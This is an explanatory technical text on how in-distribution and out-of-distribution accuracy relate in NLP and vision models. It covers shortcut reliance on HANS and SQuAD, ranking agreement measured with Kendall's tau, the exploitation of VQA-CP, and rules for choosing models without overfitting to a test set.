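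A simplified case shows how such a line can arise. There are two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs with label y are normally distributed around the point yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the OOD data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The classifier's new accuracy satisfies

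Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

The first term is a line with slope α/γ. The second differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given θ. With 10,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.01, so all the classifiers end up near the line. (This isn't a pure covariate shift. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, the labels move closer together and the same input becomes more ambiguous.)

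The argument depends on Δ being unrelated to what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. Challenge dataset makers do something similar when they select inputs on which a suspected shortcut fails. We should therefore expect a linear relation more often on data collected for another purpose than on a dataset like HANS.

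Some natural shifts break the pattern too. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection, the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

### The same pattern in question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models' in-distribution scores predict their out-of-distribution scores. It evaluated over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Nearly all the models did worse on the other datasets. Among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, the relationship between SQuAD scores and scores on the other datasets followed a common trend, whatever the model's size or architecture. Two training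 methods meant to improve robustness did not raise scores on the other datasets above that trend.

Awadalla and colleagues separated robustness from general ability by using *effective robustness*, which is a model's OOD score minus the score that the trend for fine-tuned models predicts from its ID score. The line in the example above predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, so a model with that ID accuracy and 85% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 3.5 points.

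Models that received only a prompt, with or without solved examples, were well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. This may be partly because SQuAD is not really in-distribution for a model that has never trained on it. Such a model has had little chance to learn SQuAD's peculiarities, so its score drops less on datasets that lack them. Consistent with this, GPT models lost effective robustness as Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024.

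Their main result concerns the average score over the 15 OOD datasets. A model's SQuAD score can predict that average well but predict the model's score on an individual dataset poorly.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

A shortcut can reverse the relation. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 95% of the ID examples and 50% of the OOD examples. Models differ in how often they use it and in how accurate they are otherwise:

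| Model | Answers from the shortcut (%) | Accuracy on its other answers (%) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 75 | 66 |
| B | 20 | 90 | 91 | 82 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 93 | 66 |

B scores higher than A both ID and OOD because it is better at the task. C uses the shortcut more than B does, so its ID accuracy is 2 points higher and its OOD accuracy is 16 points lower. Whether a study finds a positive or an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy therefore depends on which models it includes. Scores from a mix of weak and strong models will mostly reflect differences in general ability, while differences in shortcut use are easier to see among models of similar ability.

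Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for inverse relations between ID and OOD performance because earlier studies had reported almost none. They first used Camelyon17, taking ten copies of a neural network pretrained with different random seeds and retraining the last layer of each copy 100 times, varying the seed and the number of passes through the data. Within most copies, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The trend became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

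They then showed how a study could miss this inverse trend. When they kept only the models trained longest and plotted all ten copies together, the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. The trend disappeared because the plot no longer included the models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best ID scores likewise can't use them to check whether ID scores were a good way to choose models.

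Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy on four of five further datasets. One is a text dataset, in which a small BERT model assigns the abstracts of research papers to 172 subject categories, and the ID and OOD abstracts come from different periods. They trained the model with several methods, using ten seeds for each, and recorded both accuracies after every pass through the training data. The trade-off was clear both within and between methods. Shortcuts may not be the only cause, since the popularity of research subjects changes over time and the label frequencies therefore probably differed between the ID and OOD data.

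They also re-examined another team's published results and found an inverse relation on three NLI benchmarks, where the shifts were severe, and a positive one on question answering, where the shifts were milder. This fits their view that the relation tends to weaken and then reverse as a shift grows, until every model does badly on the most extreme shifts. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse relations occur, and they can't settle it with their own datasets because they were looking for counterexamples.

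Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

### What a positive relation implies about the test

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal reliance on spurious features. They show that the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. A dataset that produces this relation is therefore unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features, since a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined did produce it. Many researchers had taken the relation as good news,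 because it seemed to show that spurious features rarely do much harm.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest tube, and the model learned to detect the tube. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the model will do well there too. To expose the shortcut, the test needs X-rays taken before treatment.

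Benchmarks with a positive line can still be useful despite this argument. Someone who wants to know how a model will do at the second hospital can test it there. But a good score is evidence about the model's performance at that hospital, not about whether it has learned to recognise a collapsed lung.

A single dataset can contain both patterns. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as low as possible for a group of a chosen size. They chose the examples using one set of models and tested those examples on another set, so that the result would not depend on particular models.

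Their one text dataset was CivilComments, where models decide whether an online comment is toxic and the OOD comments mention different demographic groups. They used 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2. The correlation was positive across all 52,823 OOD comments, but they found a group of 25,000 comments, almost half the total, where it was about −0.3. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of comments.

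A search like this will find the most unfavourable group, so the correlation of −0.3 doesn't describe a typical half of the data. The group isn't simply a collection of hard comments either, because the comments that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation. Differences in labelling convention could still contribute, because they lower scores most for the models that learned the training convention best.

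### One hundred runs of the same model

The models in the studies above differed in architecture, training time or method. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) instead fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They tested each model on MNLI's matched development set and on HANS.

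| Test | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailments | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – subject-object swaps | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| – phrases such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| – passives | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, subsequence, non-entailments | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent, non-entailments | 3 | 24 | 13 |

The models had similar scores on MNLI and also gave similar answers, with any two agreeing on 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526. Yet one model could reject two thirds of the subject-object swaps while another accepted them all.

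The MNLI scores are almost useless for telling these runs apart. With 9,815 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 0.4 points, so the full range of 1.2 points is only three standard errors. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the model's parameters fit the training data equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. They expect even more variation if pretraining were also repeated.

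Later research supports the idea that the runs had settled on different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the runs that did well on the lexical-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate *basins*. Basins are regions of low-error parameter settings separated by settings with higher error. The paper adds that two methods of comparing the models' internal representations could distinguish the groups using only MNLI examples. ID data can therefore help reveal differences in OOD behaviour that ID accuracy misses.

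The variation also limits what researchers can conclude from a single HANS score. The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 16% on the lexical-overlap non-entailments, which is one standard deviation (12 points) below the average of the 100 runs. Suppose a researcher compares two training methods with five runs each, and both methods vary this much. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of 7.6 points, so a gain of 10 points could easily be luck.

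### Kendall's tau

To find out whether two tests rank models alike, researchers often use *Kendall's tau*, which counts pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both tests prefer the same model and discordant if they prefer different ones. With n models, C concordant pairs and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the two tests put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

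Štefánik and colleagues used it to compare OOD scores with reliance on shortcuts in question answering. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from the SQuAD validation examples that a shortcut would solve to those it would not. These are their figures for four models trained on SQuAD. NewsQA consists of questions about CNN articles, and its score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

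| Model | NewsQA score (%) | Average reliance on shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large | 46.85 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 46.90 | 3.93 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 45.20 | 4.07 |
| T5-Large | 47.45 | 4.65 |

If the two measures agree, models with higher NewsQA scores should rely less on shortcuts. ELECTRA and RoBERTa do better than DeBERTa on both measures, which gives two concordant pairs. The other four pairs are discordant. Three of them involve T5, which has the best NewsQA score but relies on shortcuts the most. In the fourth, RoBERTa beats ELECTRA by 0.05 points on NewsQA but relies on shortcuts more. The result is τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. With so few models, this value is fragile, and reversing the NewsQA order of RoBERTa and ELECTRA would bring it to 0.

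### Five OOD datasets and five shortcuts

The full study covers ten models. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Štefánik and colleagues trained the other five themselves. All ten learned the task from SQuAD alone. The five shortcuts are to choose an answer that

- is close to words from the question
- contains words from the question
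- shares rare words with the question
- has a typical length
- is the first name of the type the question asks for.

The researchers ranked the models by their average reliance on these shortcuts, then by their scores on SQuAD and on each OOD dataset.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | τ with average shortcut reliance | Pairs ranked alike (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia quizzes | 0.81 | 91 |
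| AdversarialQA | People trying to mislead models | 0.76 | 88 |
| NewsQA | News articles | 0.75 | 88 |
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.70 | 85 |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 0.25 | 63 |
| NaturalQuestions | Google searches | 0.09 | 55 |

(The values of τ come from the paper's chart of correlations. One of its tables gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order unchanged. The percentages follow from τ if there are no ties.)

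Three OOD datasets tracked shortcut reliance slightly better than the ID validation set, and two did much worse. NaturalQuestions was barely better than chance. Ten models give only 45 pairs, so the small differences mean little. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so there isn't enough data to conclude that TriviaQA tracks shortcut reliance better than SQuAD, or that SearchQA does better than chance. SQuAD also had an advantage, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same validation examples as the ID score. A model that gets nearly all of those examples right can't score much lower on one part than on the other.

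The OOD datasets also differ in how they rank the models. The published scores give a τ of 0.96 between TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, which order only one pair of models differently, but 0.07 between TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions and −0.09 between SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. DeBERTa came first of the ten models on TriviaQA and eighth on NaturalQuestions.

This result is compatible with the steady trend that Awadalla and colleagues found with many of the same datasets, because they averaged over 15 datasets and included very weak models as well as strong ones. The ten models here all scored between 81% and 89% on SQuAD, a range so narrow that general ability is no longer the main influence on the ranking. Someone choosing between good models is usually comparing them within a similarly narrow range.

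### How much a poor choice of dataset costs

Štefánik and colleagues found that the rankings agreed fairly well about the worst models and less well about the best. BERT, which relied on shortcuts the most, came ninth or tenth on every dataset except SearchQA, where it came sixth. On three of the five OOD datasets, the top model was not the one that relied on shortcuts the least. T5 came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, and the researchers report that choosing a model by these datasets can lead to 23% greater reliance on shortcuts. The averages they list, 4.65% for T5 and 3.61% for ELECTRA, give a difference of 29%. By either figure, T5 relies more on shortcuts than the model with the best ordinary SQuAD score, but only by about one percentage point of relative accuracy.

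Agreement also varied by shortcut, which the averages don't show. Models relied most on answer length, with relative drops of 10% to 17%, but no OOD dataset was a good indicator of this reliance. The highest τ was 0.29, and for NaturalQuestions it was −0.47, so models that did well there tended to rely more on answer length. Several datasets were good indicators of the tendency to choose answers near words from the question, with a τ of 0.78 for TriviaQA and 0.82 for AdversarialQA.

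### Shortcuts that datasets share

An OOD dataset can't reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut also works on that dataset. To test whether the five OOD datasets have this problem, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each of them and measured the model's reliance on the same shortcuts, again using SQuAD's validation set.

| Training dataset | Average reliance on shortcuts (%) |
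|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 |

Models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, without seeing SQuAD, still relied significantly on three and four, respectively, of the seven shortcuts that the researchers inspected on SQuAD. The datasets may differ in topics and sources, but in all of them an answer tends to be near the question's words or to have a certain length. A shortcut learned from SQuAD can therefore raise a model's score on the OOD test, and a higher OOD score may partly reflect greater use of the shortcut.

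The figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA probably overstate how much models learn to rely on shortcuts from those datasets. SQuAD is an OOD test for models trained on either dataset, and unfamiliar questions may be hardest when no shortcut is available. This could increase the drop even if the models don't rely more on shortcuts.

TriviaQA was the best of the datasets for ranking models but one of the worst for training them, so a dataset's quality for one purpose is a poor guide to its quality for the other. Štefánik and colleagues checked whether the size of the datasets, the length of the passages or their format could explain the results. They found no explanation for the training results, but noticed that the two datasets least useful for evaluation have unusual formats. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text,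 so a score on either may largely measure how well a model handles the format.

### Newer models

Štefánik and colleagues studied only models that select a span of text, and only shortcuts that earlier researchers had identified. They kept to question answering because other tasks have fewer documented shortcuts, with only three in NLI and one for models that learn from examples in a prompt.

Two more recent papers are relevant to larger models, though neither repeats the comparison with shortcuts. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning large language models for NLI improved ID accuracy but came with a large drop in OOD performance. ID and OOD performance were again inversely related, this time in models far more capable than BERT. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports such large variance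 in generalisation performance that it recommends testing on several OOD datasets. Using several datasets guards against relying on an unrepresentative one, but it will not reveal a shortcut that they all share.

It is often unclear which data count as ID for a prompted model, so it is hard even to ask whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. Researchers can still compare how these models rank on several datasets. They can also use a divided dataset to measure reliance on a known shortcut, since that doesn't require access to the training data.

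## The risks of choosing a model by its out-of-distribution score

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep one. If they choose by accuracy on an ID validation set, they may keep one that relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the validation data. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, C had the highest ID accuracy because it used the shortcut most. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) with high accuracy on data from the training domains did badly on the test domain, and names a spurious correlation in the validation set as a major cause.

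An OOD test is meant to show how a model copes with data its developers did not prepare for. If they compare fifty versions on the test set and keep the best, they have prepared for that set, and the chosen version's score is no longer good evidence of how it will do on the next unfamiliar dataset.

### How VQA-CP reversed the usual answers

The best-documented case comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, usually by choosing from more than 1,000 possible answers. A model can often guess the answer from the first few words of the question without using the image, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers ignored the premise. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" is "yes".

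Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") in 2018 to penalise this habit. They redivided an existing dataset, VQA v2, in three steps:

1. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words.
2. They grouped together all examples with the same question type and the same answer.
3. They assigned the groups at random to the training or test set, while making sure that most words in the test questions also occurred in training questions.

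Suppose most of the "Is there a" questions with the answer "yes" go into the training set. The test set then gets mostly "no" questions, because the two sets split one pool of questions. Teney, Kafle and colleagues, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), describe the result as an approximate inversion. For a given question type, an answer's probability in the training set is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its probability in the test set.

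Redividing the data did not change the correct answer to any question about any image. The resulting shift is therefore close to a covariate shift for the full input, but it is an extreme concept shift for a model that uses only the first few words of the question.

### Three practices that defeated the test

VQA-CP became the standard out-of-distribution test for visual question answering, and published scores rose steadily. Teney, Kafle and colleagues found three common practices that made the scores misleading.

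Most methods exploited the way the test was built. Some made the model's answers depend less on the question in general, and others used the question type directly. Both approaches help when the test answers invert the training answers, but they would do little about a bias in the images, for example.

Almost all researchers also used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Some recognised the problem and argued that they had no alternative.

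Finally, researchers measured in-distribution accuracy on a different model from the one they tested out of distribution. They used a second copy of their system, trained and tested on VQA v2. The designers of VQA v2 had paired each question with two images that lead to different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that inverts the training frequencies has little to invert in such data, so it appears harmless when judged by the second copy's accuracy.

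To show how much these practices could achieve, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built systems with no practical use. One answers without using the image. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in the training data, then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to the inverse of that count. Another is an ordinary trained model that is not allowed to give its top answer. They held out 8,000 training examples to measure in-distribution accuracy on the same model.

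| System | ID, all questions (%) | OOD, all (%) | OOD, yes/no (%) | OOD, numbers (%) | OOD, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Guessing with training frequencies | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Guessing with inverted frequencies | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained model, top answer forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
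| Best published overall score listed | not given | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on questions about numbers and on yes/no questions, where the best published method scored 72.8%. It is still a bad system overall. Its overall OOD score is lower than the ordinary model's, because a random guess among a thousand other answers is almost never right. Its ID accuracy is also lower, at 24% compared with 65%.

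The table's figures imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% ask for numbers and 56% are other kinds. A simple classifier can tell these kinds apart more than 99% of the time. A system that guessed on yes/no and number questions and used the ordinary model on the rest would therefore score about 56% overall, four points above the best published score, without having learned anything new about images.

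### A setting that looked best on the test set

Researchers can end up using inverted guessing unintentionally. A random guess can beat a trained model on some question types, so a model may do best on the test set very early in training. Anyone who uses the test score to decide when to stop training may then keep a model that has barely learned the task.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed a similar effect with a typical remedy for shortcuts. During training, they also gave the model each question with a random wrong image and penalised it for scoring the correct answer highly, since it could only have got that answer from the question. A weight λ set the strength of the penalty.

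| λ | ID, same model (%) | OOD, all (%) | OOD, other questions (%) | ID, copy retrained on VQA v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.7 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

A researcher who chooses λ by the overall OOD score will pick 12 and report a gain of almost 17 points, nearly all of it from yes/no and number questions. On the other questions, which are hard to guess, λ = 12 is no real improvement on the ordinary model, while λ = 5 gains two points. Choosing 12 also lowers ID accuracy by 10.5 points on the same model but by only 2.7 on the retrained copy, so the usual check would have missed most of the drop.

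Teney, Kafle and colleagues call choosing a model by its out-of-distribution score an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. They recommend testing the same model on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data and concentrating on questions that are hard to guess. They also warn that information about the test set can leak in less obvious ways. For example, some methods learned from records of where people look in an image. These records exist for only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happen to resemble the test set's answers more than the other training answers do.

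VQA-CP is unusually easy to exploit because one simple rule relates its test answers to its training answers. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, two reviewers asked whether other datasets have the same problem. Part of the answer is statistical and does not depend on how a test set was built.

### Luck on the test items

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 60% on some OOD distribution, and a developer tests each of them on 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard error of

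√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155,

or 1.55 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 100 such scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore appear to have an accuracy of about 63.9%, which is 3.9 points too high, although it is no better than the others. The expected excess depends on the number of models and the number of test examples:

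| Test examples | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |

When models make many of the same mistakes, their scores vary less around their common average, so the winner's score is inflated less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, the excess falls from 3.9 points to about 2.7. The usual remedy is to choose the model on one half of the data and report its score on the other half, which brings the winner's score back to 60%.

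### Gains that belong to one test set

Suppose now that the test set is so large that luck no longer matters, and that the models really do differ on it, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some of the difference is general robustness, which would help on any shifted dataset. The rest comes from features of this one dataset, such as its typical answer length or its format. Let a model's score, measured from the average, be

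T = G + S,

where G is the general part and S the specific part, and the two are independent. If a quarter of the variance is general, G has a standard deviation of 1 point and S one of 1.73. The best of 100 models will score about 2.5 × 2 = 5 points above average. Its expected general part is

E[G | T] = (Var G / Var T) × T = ¼ × 5 = 1.25 points.

On a new dataset that shares only the general part, the winner's 5-point lead over an average model thus shrinks to 1.25 points. The developer could not discover this by using a bigger test set from the first dataset or by splitting it in half, because the 5-point lead is real there and would appear again on fresh examples.

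Both effects usually occur together. With the same 100 models and only 1,000 test examples, the winner would score 6.3 points above average. About 4.0 points of that lead would remain on fresh examples from the same dataset, and about 1.0 point would remain on a new dataset.

The share of general variance is an assumption here, and there is no standard value for it. The disagreement between question-answering datasets described earlier suggests that this share can be small when all the candidates are good models.

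### Choosing models by their HANS scores

HANS creates the same temptation as VQA-CP. Researchers who want a model to avoid the word-overlap shortcut will be inclined to choose settings by HANS score, because ordinary validation data can hardly show whether a model uses the shortcut. If examples that contradict the shortcut are as rare in MNLI's development set as in its training set, only about six of the development set's 9,815 pairs contradict it.

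Choosing a model by its out-of-distribution score can make an ineffective method appear to produce a large gain, because repeated runs of one training method differ by a standard deviation of 12 points on the lexical-overlap non-entailments. If the inventor of a method with no effect tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the best score, the method will seem to raise accuracy from 28% to about 50%, since the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. For a fair comparison, ordinary training would need 20 attempts too.

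The chosen model would probably do about as well on new sentences from the same templates, because with 5,000 pairs the sampling error is below one percentage point. But the improvement may not extend even to similar templates. None of the 100 BERT runs scored above 4% on passive sentences, so choosing among them could not have fixed that failure.

HANS has a safeguard that VQA-CP lacks. Half of its pairs are entailments, so a model that inverts the overlap shortcut scores only 50% overall. The safeguard works only if researchers choose models by their scores on both halves.

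### What each selection rule assumes

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies *domain generalisation*, in which a model learns from several domains and then has to work on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as training the model. Like any learning problem, it needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They regard a training method as incomplete without a rule for choosing these settings.

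Their comparison includes three rules. Other researchers have proposed further ones:

| Selection rule | Data used for choosing | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | Held-out examples from the training domains | The test data are similar to the training data |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn | All the domains, including the test domain, come from one wider population |
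| Separate shifted validation set | A dataset unlike both the training and the test data | Models that do well on one shift do well on another |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | Training examples, weighted to resemble the test inputs | Covariate shift, shared support and known weights |
| Average over several shifted sets | Several datasets, none of them the final test | Their common part also matters in use |
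| Test-domain validation | Examples from the test domain | The developer has such examples before choosing |

*Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses a separate shifted validation set and states the assumption in the table. In the example with general and specific parts, this rule would pick a model that is 5 points above average on the validation set and 1.25 points above on the test set. The gain is small, but the developer would at least report 1.25 rather than 5.

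Test-domain validation, which many papers call *oracle* selection, is reasonable for a company that already has labelled data from its new customers, but it is not a valid simulation of unforeseen data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test domain. In their experiments, they allowed each method 20 queries to the test domain, one per setting, using only the final checkpoint. They also mention adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, which makes repeated queries less informative.

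### How much the rule matters in practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the three rules on seven image datasets. They drew 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine training methods and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total. These are the average OOD accuracies of ordinary training and two results on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label differently across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method designed to ignore such unstable features.

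| Selection rule | Ordinary training, seven datasets (%) | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when the researcher chooses the settings on the test domain, but the two methods are equal when the researcher chooses them on in-distribution validation data. Comparing IRM tuned on test data with ordinary training tuned on in-distribution data would have shown a gain of 18 points.

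Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than ID validation, although it seems better suited to the problem because it at least tests each setting on a domain the model has not seen. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are 69.5% for ID validation and 68.7% for leave-one-domain-out. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so when one is the test domain and the developer leaves out another, the model trains on a single domain, where nothing distinguishes a stable feature from an unstable one. Leave-one-domain-out selection should work better with many domains.

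No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under the same selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same with fourteen methods in the later published version. Many earlier claims of improvement may therefore have come from better tuning. These results all concern images, and the ranking of the selection rules could differ for text.

### Choosing by the worst group

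A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can divide the ID validation data into groups, such as entailments and non-entailments with high word overlap, and choose the model with the highest *worst-group accuracy*, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it scores lowest. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence from Idrissi and colleagues that choosing by average ID accuracy can do much worse.

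The rule needs a group label for each example, and the paper argues that using it counts as oracle selection for any method that claims to work without such labels. The rule also needs enough examples in the smallest group. With six contradicting pairs in MNLI's development set, one answer changes a model's score on that group by 17 points, so choosing a model by that score would be almost random.

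### Importance weights for model selection

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, adapt cross-validation to covariate shift by multiplying each validation error by the importance weight of its example. If the researcher leaves out one example at a time, the estimate is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xⱼ) ℓ(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ),

where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without example j. They prove that under covariate shift its expected value equals the expected test error of a model trained on n − 1 examples, for any type of model and any loss. The proof assumes that the weights are finite and known.

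They tested the rule on an artificial problem with two labels, in which the test inputs lay mostly at the edge of the training inputs. The task was to choose how strongly to weight the examples during training. Ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 13.2%, the weighted version gave 10.8%, and the best possible choice gave 9.0%. On 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, where the signals drift between sessions, the weighted version gave a lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three sets, by at most 1.3 points, and the same error on the other 11.

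The brain recordings had between two and six input variables, but a sentence has far more. Sugiyama et al. (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, warn that calculating weights from estimates of the two input distributions tends to work badly in high dimensions, so they propose estimating the weights directly.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller point out that an estimate can be right on average but vary too much to be a good basis for choosing a model. In the earlier example of 100 equal models, if a few large weights reduce the information in 1,000 validation examples to that of 100, the standard error rises from 1.55 to 4.9 points. The best score is then about 12 points too high, and the developer is choosing mainly by luck.

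### Several shifts and ID accuracy together

Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend tests with several types and degrees of shift. In the model of general and specific parts, averaging scores over four shifted datasets whose specific parts are independent reduces the specific variance from 3 to 0.75, while the general variance stays at 1. The best of 100 models by this average has an expected general part of 1.9 points, compared with 1.25 when the choice is based on one dataset. The upper limit is 2.5, which a developer could expect only by observing general robustness directly.

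Using four datasets helps less if the same shortcut works on all of them, because this calculation counts success from that shortcut as general robustness. This is one reason to add a challenge dataset to a collection of natural ones.

Reporting ID accuracy beside the OOD scores takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the inverted guesser. When one model is better ID and another is better OOD, the choice also depends on how often the model will receive each kind of input. For example, a model that scores 4 points higher than another on shifted inputs and 1 point lower on familiar ones is the better choice if more than a fifth of its future inputs are shifted.

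### A comparison on new combinations of familiar features

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) compared selection rules for vision models, not language models. The models had to recognise new combinations of familiar properties, such as a green apple after seeing yellow apples and green bananas. Most of the pictures were computer-generated.

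The researchers used the records of more than 3,600 training runs. For each run, they took the checkpoint that a rule would have chosen and compared its test accuracy with that of the best checkpoint in the same run. The rules were

- accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training data
- accuracy on one combination of properties left out of the training data
- a mixture of the two, ID + (OOD − 100)/10, with both accuracies in percent.

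In the mixture, one point of ID accuracy counts as much as ten points of OOD accuracy, so a checkpoint with 93% ID and 85% OOD accuracy narrowly beats one with 95% ID and 60% OOD accuracy.

ID validation came closest to the best checkpoint but still fell short by 9.26 points on average, while OOD validation fell short by 9.97. Camposampiero and colleagues place the mixture between the two, although the shortfall they give for it also works out to 9.97 points.

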